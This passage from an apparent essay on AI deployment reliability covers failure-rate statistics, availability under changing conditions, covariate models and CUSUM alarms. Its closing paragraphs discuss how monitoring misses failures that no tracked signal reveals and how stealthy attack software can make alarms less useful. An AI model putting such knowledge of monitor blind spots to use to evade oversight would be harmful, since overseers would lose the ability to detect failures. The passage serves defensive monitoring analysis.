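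The mean time to serious harm can also be infinite. If the monthly hazard starts at 1% and halves every month, only about 2% of deployments ever cause serious harm. The mean over all deployments is infinite because the other 98% never do, even though 1% of deployments cause serious harm in the first month.

Availability has a similar problem. Lau and Yano (2026), in *The Law of Large Numbers for Time-inhomogeneous Markov Chains under General Conditions*, prove what remains true when the matrices vary. Let A<sub>k</sub> be 1 if the system works in week k and 0 if it doesn't, and let a<sub>k</sub> be the probability that it works in that week. Under conditions that make the chain gradually forget its starting state,

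(1/n) Σ<sub>k</sub> A<sub>k</sub> − (1/n) Σ<sub>k</sub> a<sub>k</sub> → 0.

The observed availability therefore approaches the average of the weekly probabilities, but that average may keep changing. Suppose a system alternates between versions that work 99% and 90% of the time, and each version runs for twice as long as the one before. When a version ends, it has run for about two-thirds of the time since launch, so the availability since launch keeps swinging between about 96% and 93%.

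Regular cycles are less troublesome. In a two-state example by Lau and Yano, the chance of leaving the first state at step n is 1/3 + sin(n)/6, and the chance of returning is 1/4 + cos(n)/8. The long-run average exists because the state probabilities vary continuously with the position of n on a circle, and the whole numbers spread evenly around that circle. Lau and Yano leave that question open. The chain spends about 59% of its time in the second state. Averaging the matrices first would give 57%, so an analyst needs the full sequence even for a regular cycle.

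Every deployment ends, so a company can give the expected number of failures or the availability for a stated period and doesn't need a long-run limit. It can also list the versions and conditions it expects during that period.

### What the established tools can and can't repair

Reliability engineers could fairly object that their field stopped assuming constant conditions long ago. Growth models such as Goel–Okumoto let the failure rate fall as a team fixes faults. Regression models relate the rate to covariates (measured conditions) such as software version, connected tools or memory policy. Sequential tests detect changes in the rate when the date of the change isn't known in advance. Pan and colleagues recommend all of these for AI.

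They cite a laboratory test in which researchers attacked an image classifier with distortions of set strengths while retraining it. Growth models followed the discovery of faults better when they included covariates such as the mix and strength of the attacks. There are also classical models for rates that depend on history. In a driving simulation that Pan and colleagues describe, researchers injected errors into some parts of a car's perception software and modelled the error rate of part m as

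λ<sub>m</sub>(t | H) = λ<sub>m</sub><sup>0</sup>(t | H<sub>m</sub>) + Σ<sub>k≠m</sub> λ<sub>m,k</sub>(t | H<sub>k</sub>).

The first term covers the part's own errors, and the others add the effect of past errors in other parts. Models that treated the parts as independent fitted worse. Reliability theory can therefore handle change that depends on past events, provided that someone knows which events matter and has recorded them. In both studies, the researchers chose the attacks or errors. A company running a deployed system usually can't choose the attacks, and may not recognize a new kind.

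Sequential tests need less advance knowledge, but they have to wait for failures. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, keeps a running score of the evidence for a change. If the usual rate is λ<sub>0</sub> failures a week and the company wants to detect a rise to λ<sub>1</sub>, then x<sub>n</sub> failures in week n change the score to

S<sub>n</sub> = max(0, S<sub>n−1</sub> + x<sub>n</sub> ln(λ<sub>1</sub>/λ<sub>0</sub>) − (λ<sub>1</sub> − λ<sub>0</sub>)).

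If an alarm sounds when the score reaches a threshold of 4, false alarms are on average at least e<sup>4</sup>, or about 55, weeks apart. If minor faults rise from two to four a week, the alarm takes about five or six weeks to sound, during which about 20 faults occur. Detecting a doubling of serious harms with the same threshold would also take about 20 serious harms. The company therefore has to watch minor faults instead and assume that the two rates rise together. This assumption fails in the example of the forgotten key, because the number of faults stays the same while each becomes much more dangerous.

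A sequential test also can't detect a change that doesn't affect what it measures. In a study of AI agents that Bajaj cites, accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five periods while the variety of the outputs fell by a factor of 6.5, so an alarm on accuracy would not have gone off. Bajaj distinguishes failures that an available but unused check would catch, such as personal data in an agent's answers, from failures that no available signal reveals. A company can deal with the first kind by adding the check, but the second kind requires a new source of evidence, such as human ratings of the agent's answers.

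Attackers can also make an existing alarm less useful. As Martin notes, the AI-driven attacks of autumn 2026 were noisy and so easy to detect, but the NCSC warned that future attack software might prioritise stealth. A covariate model fitted to the noisy attacks would then underestimate the number of quiet ones, and a fall in alarms could mean either fewer attacks or better-hidden ones. To tell which, the company could stage its own attacks without warning the monitoring staff and count how many the staff catch.
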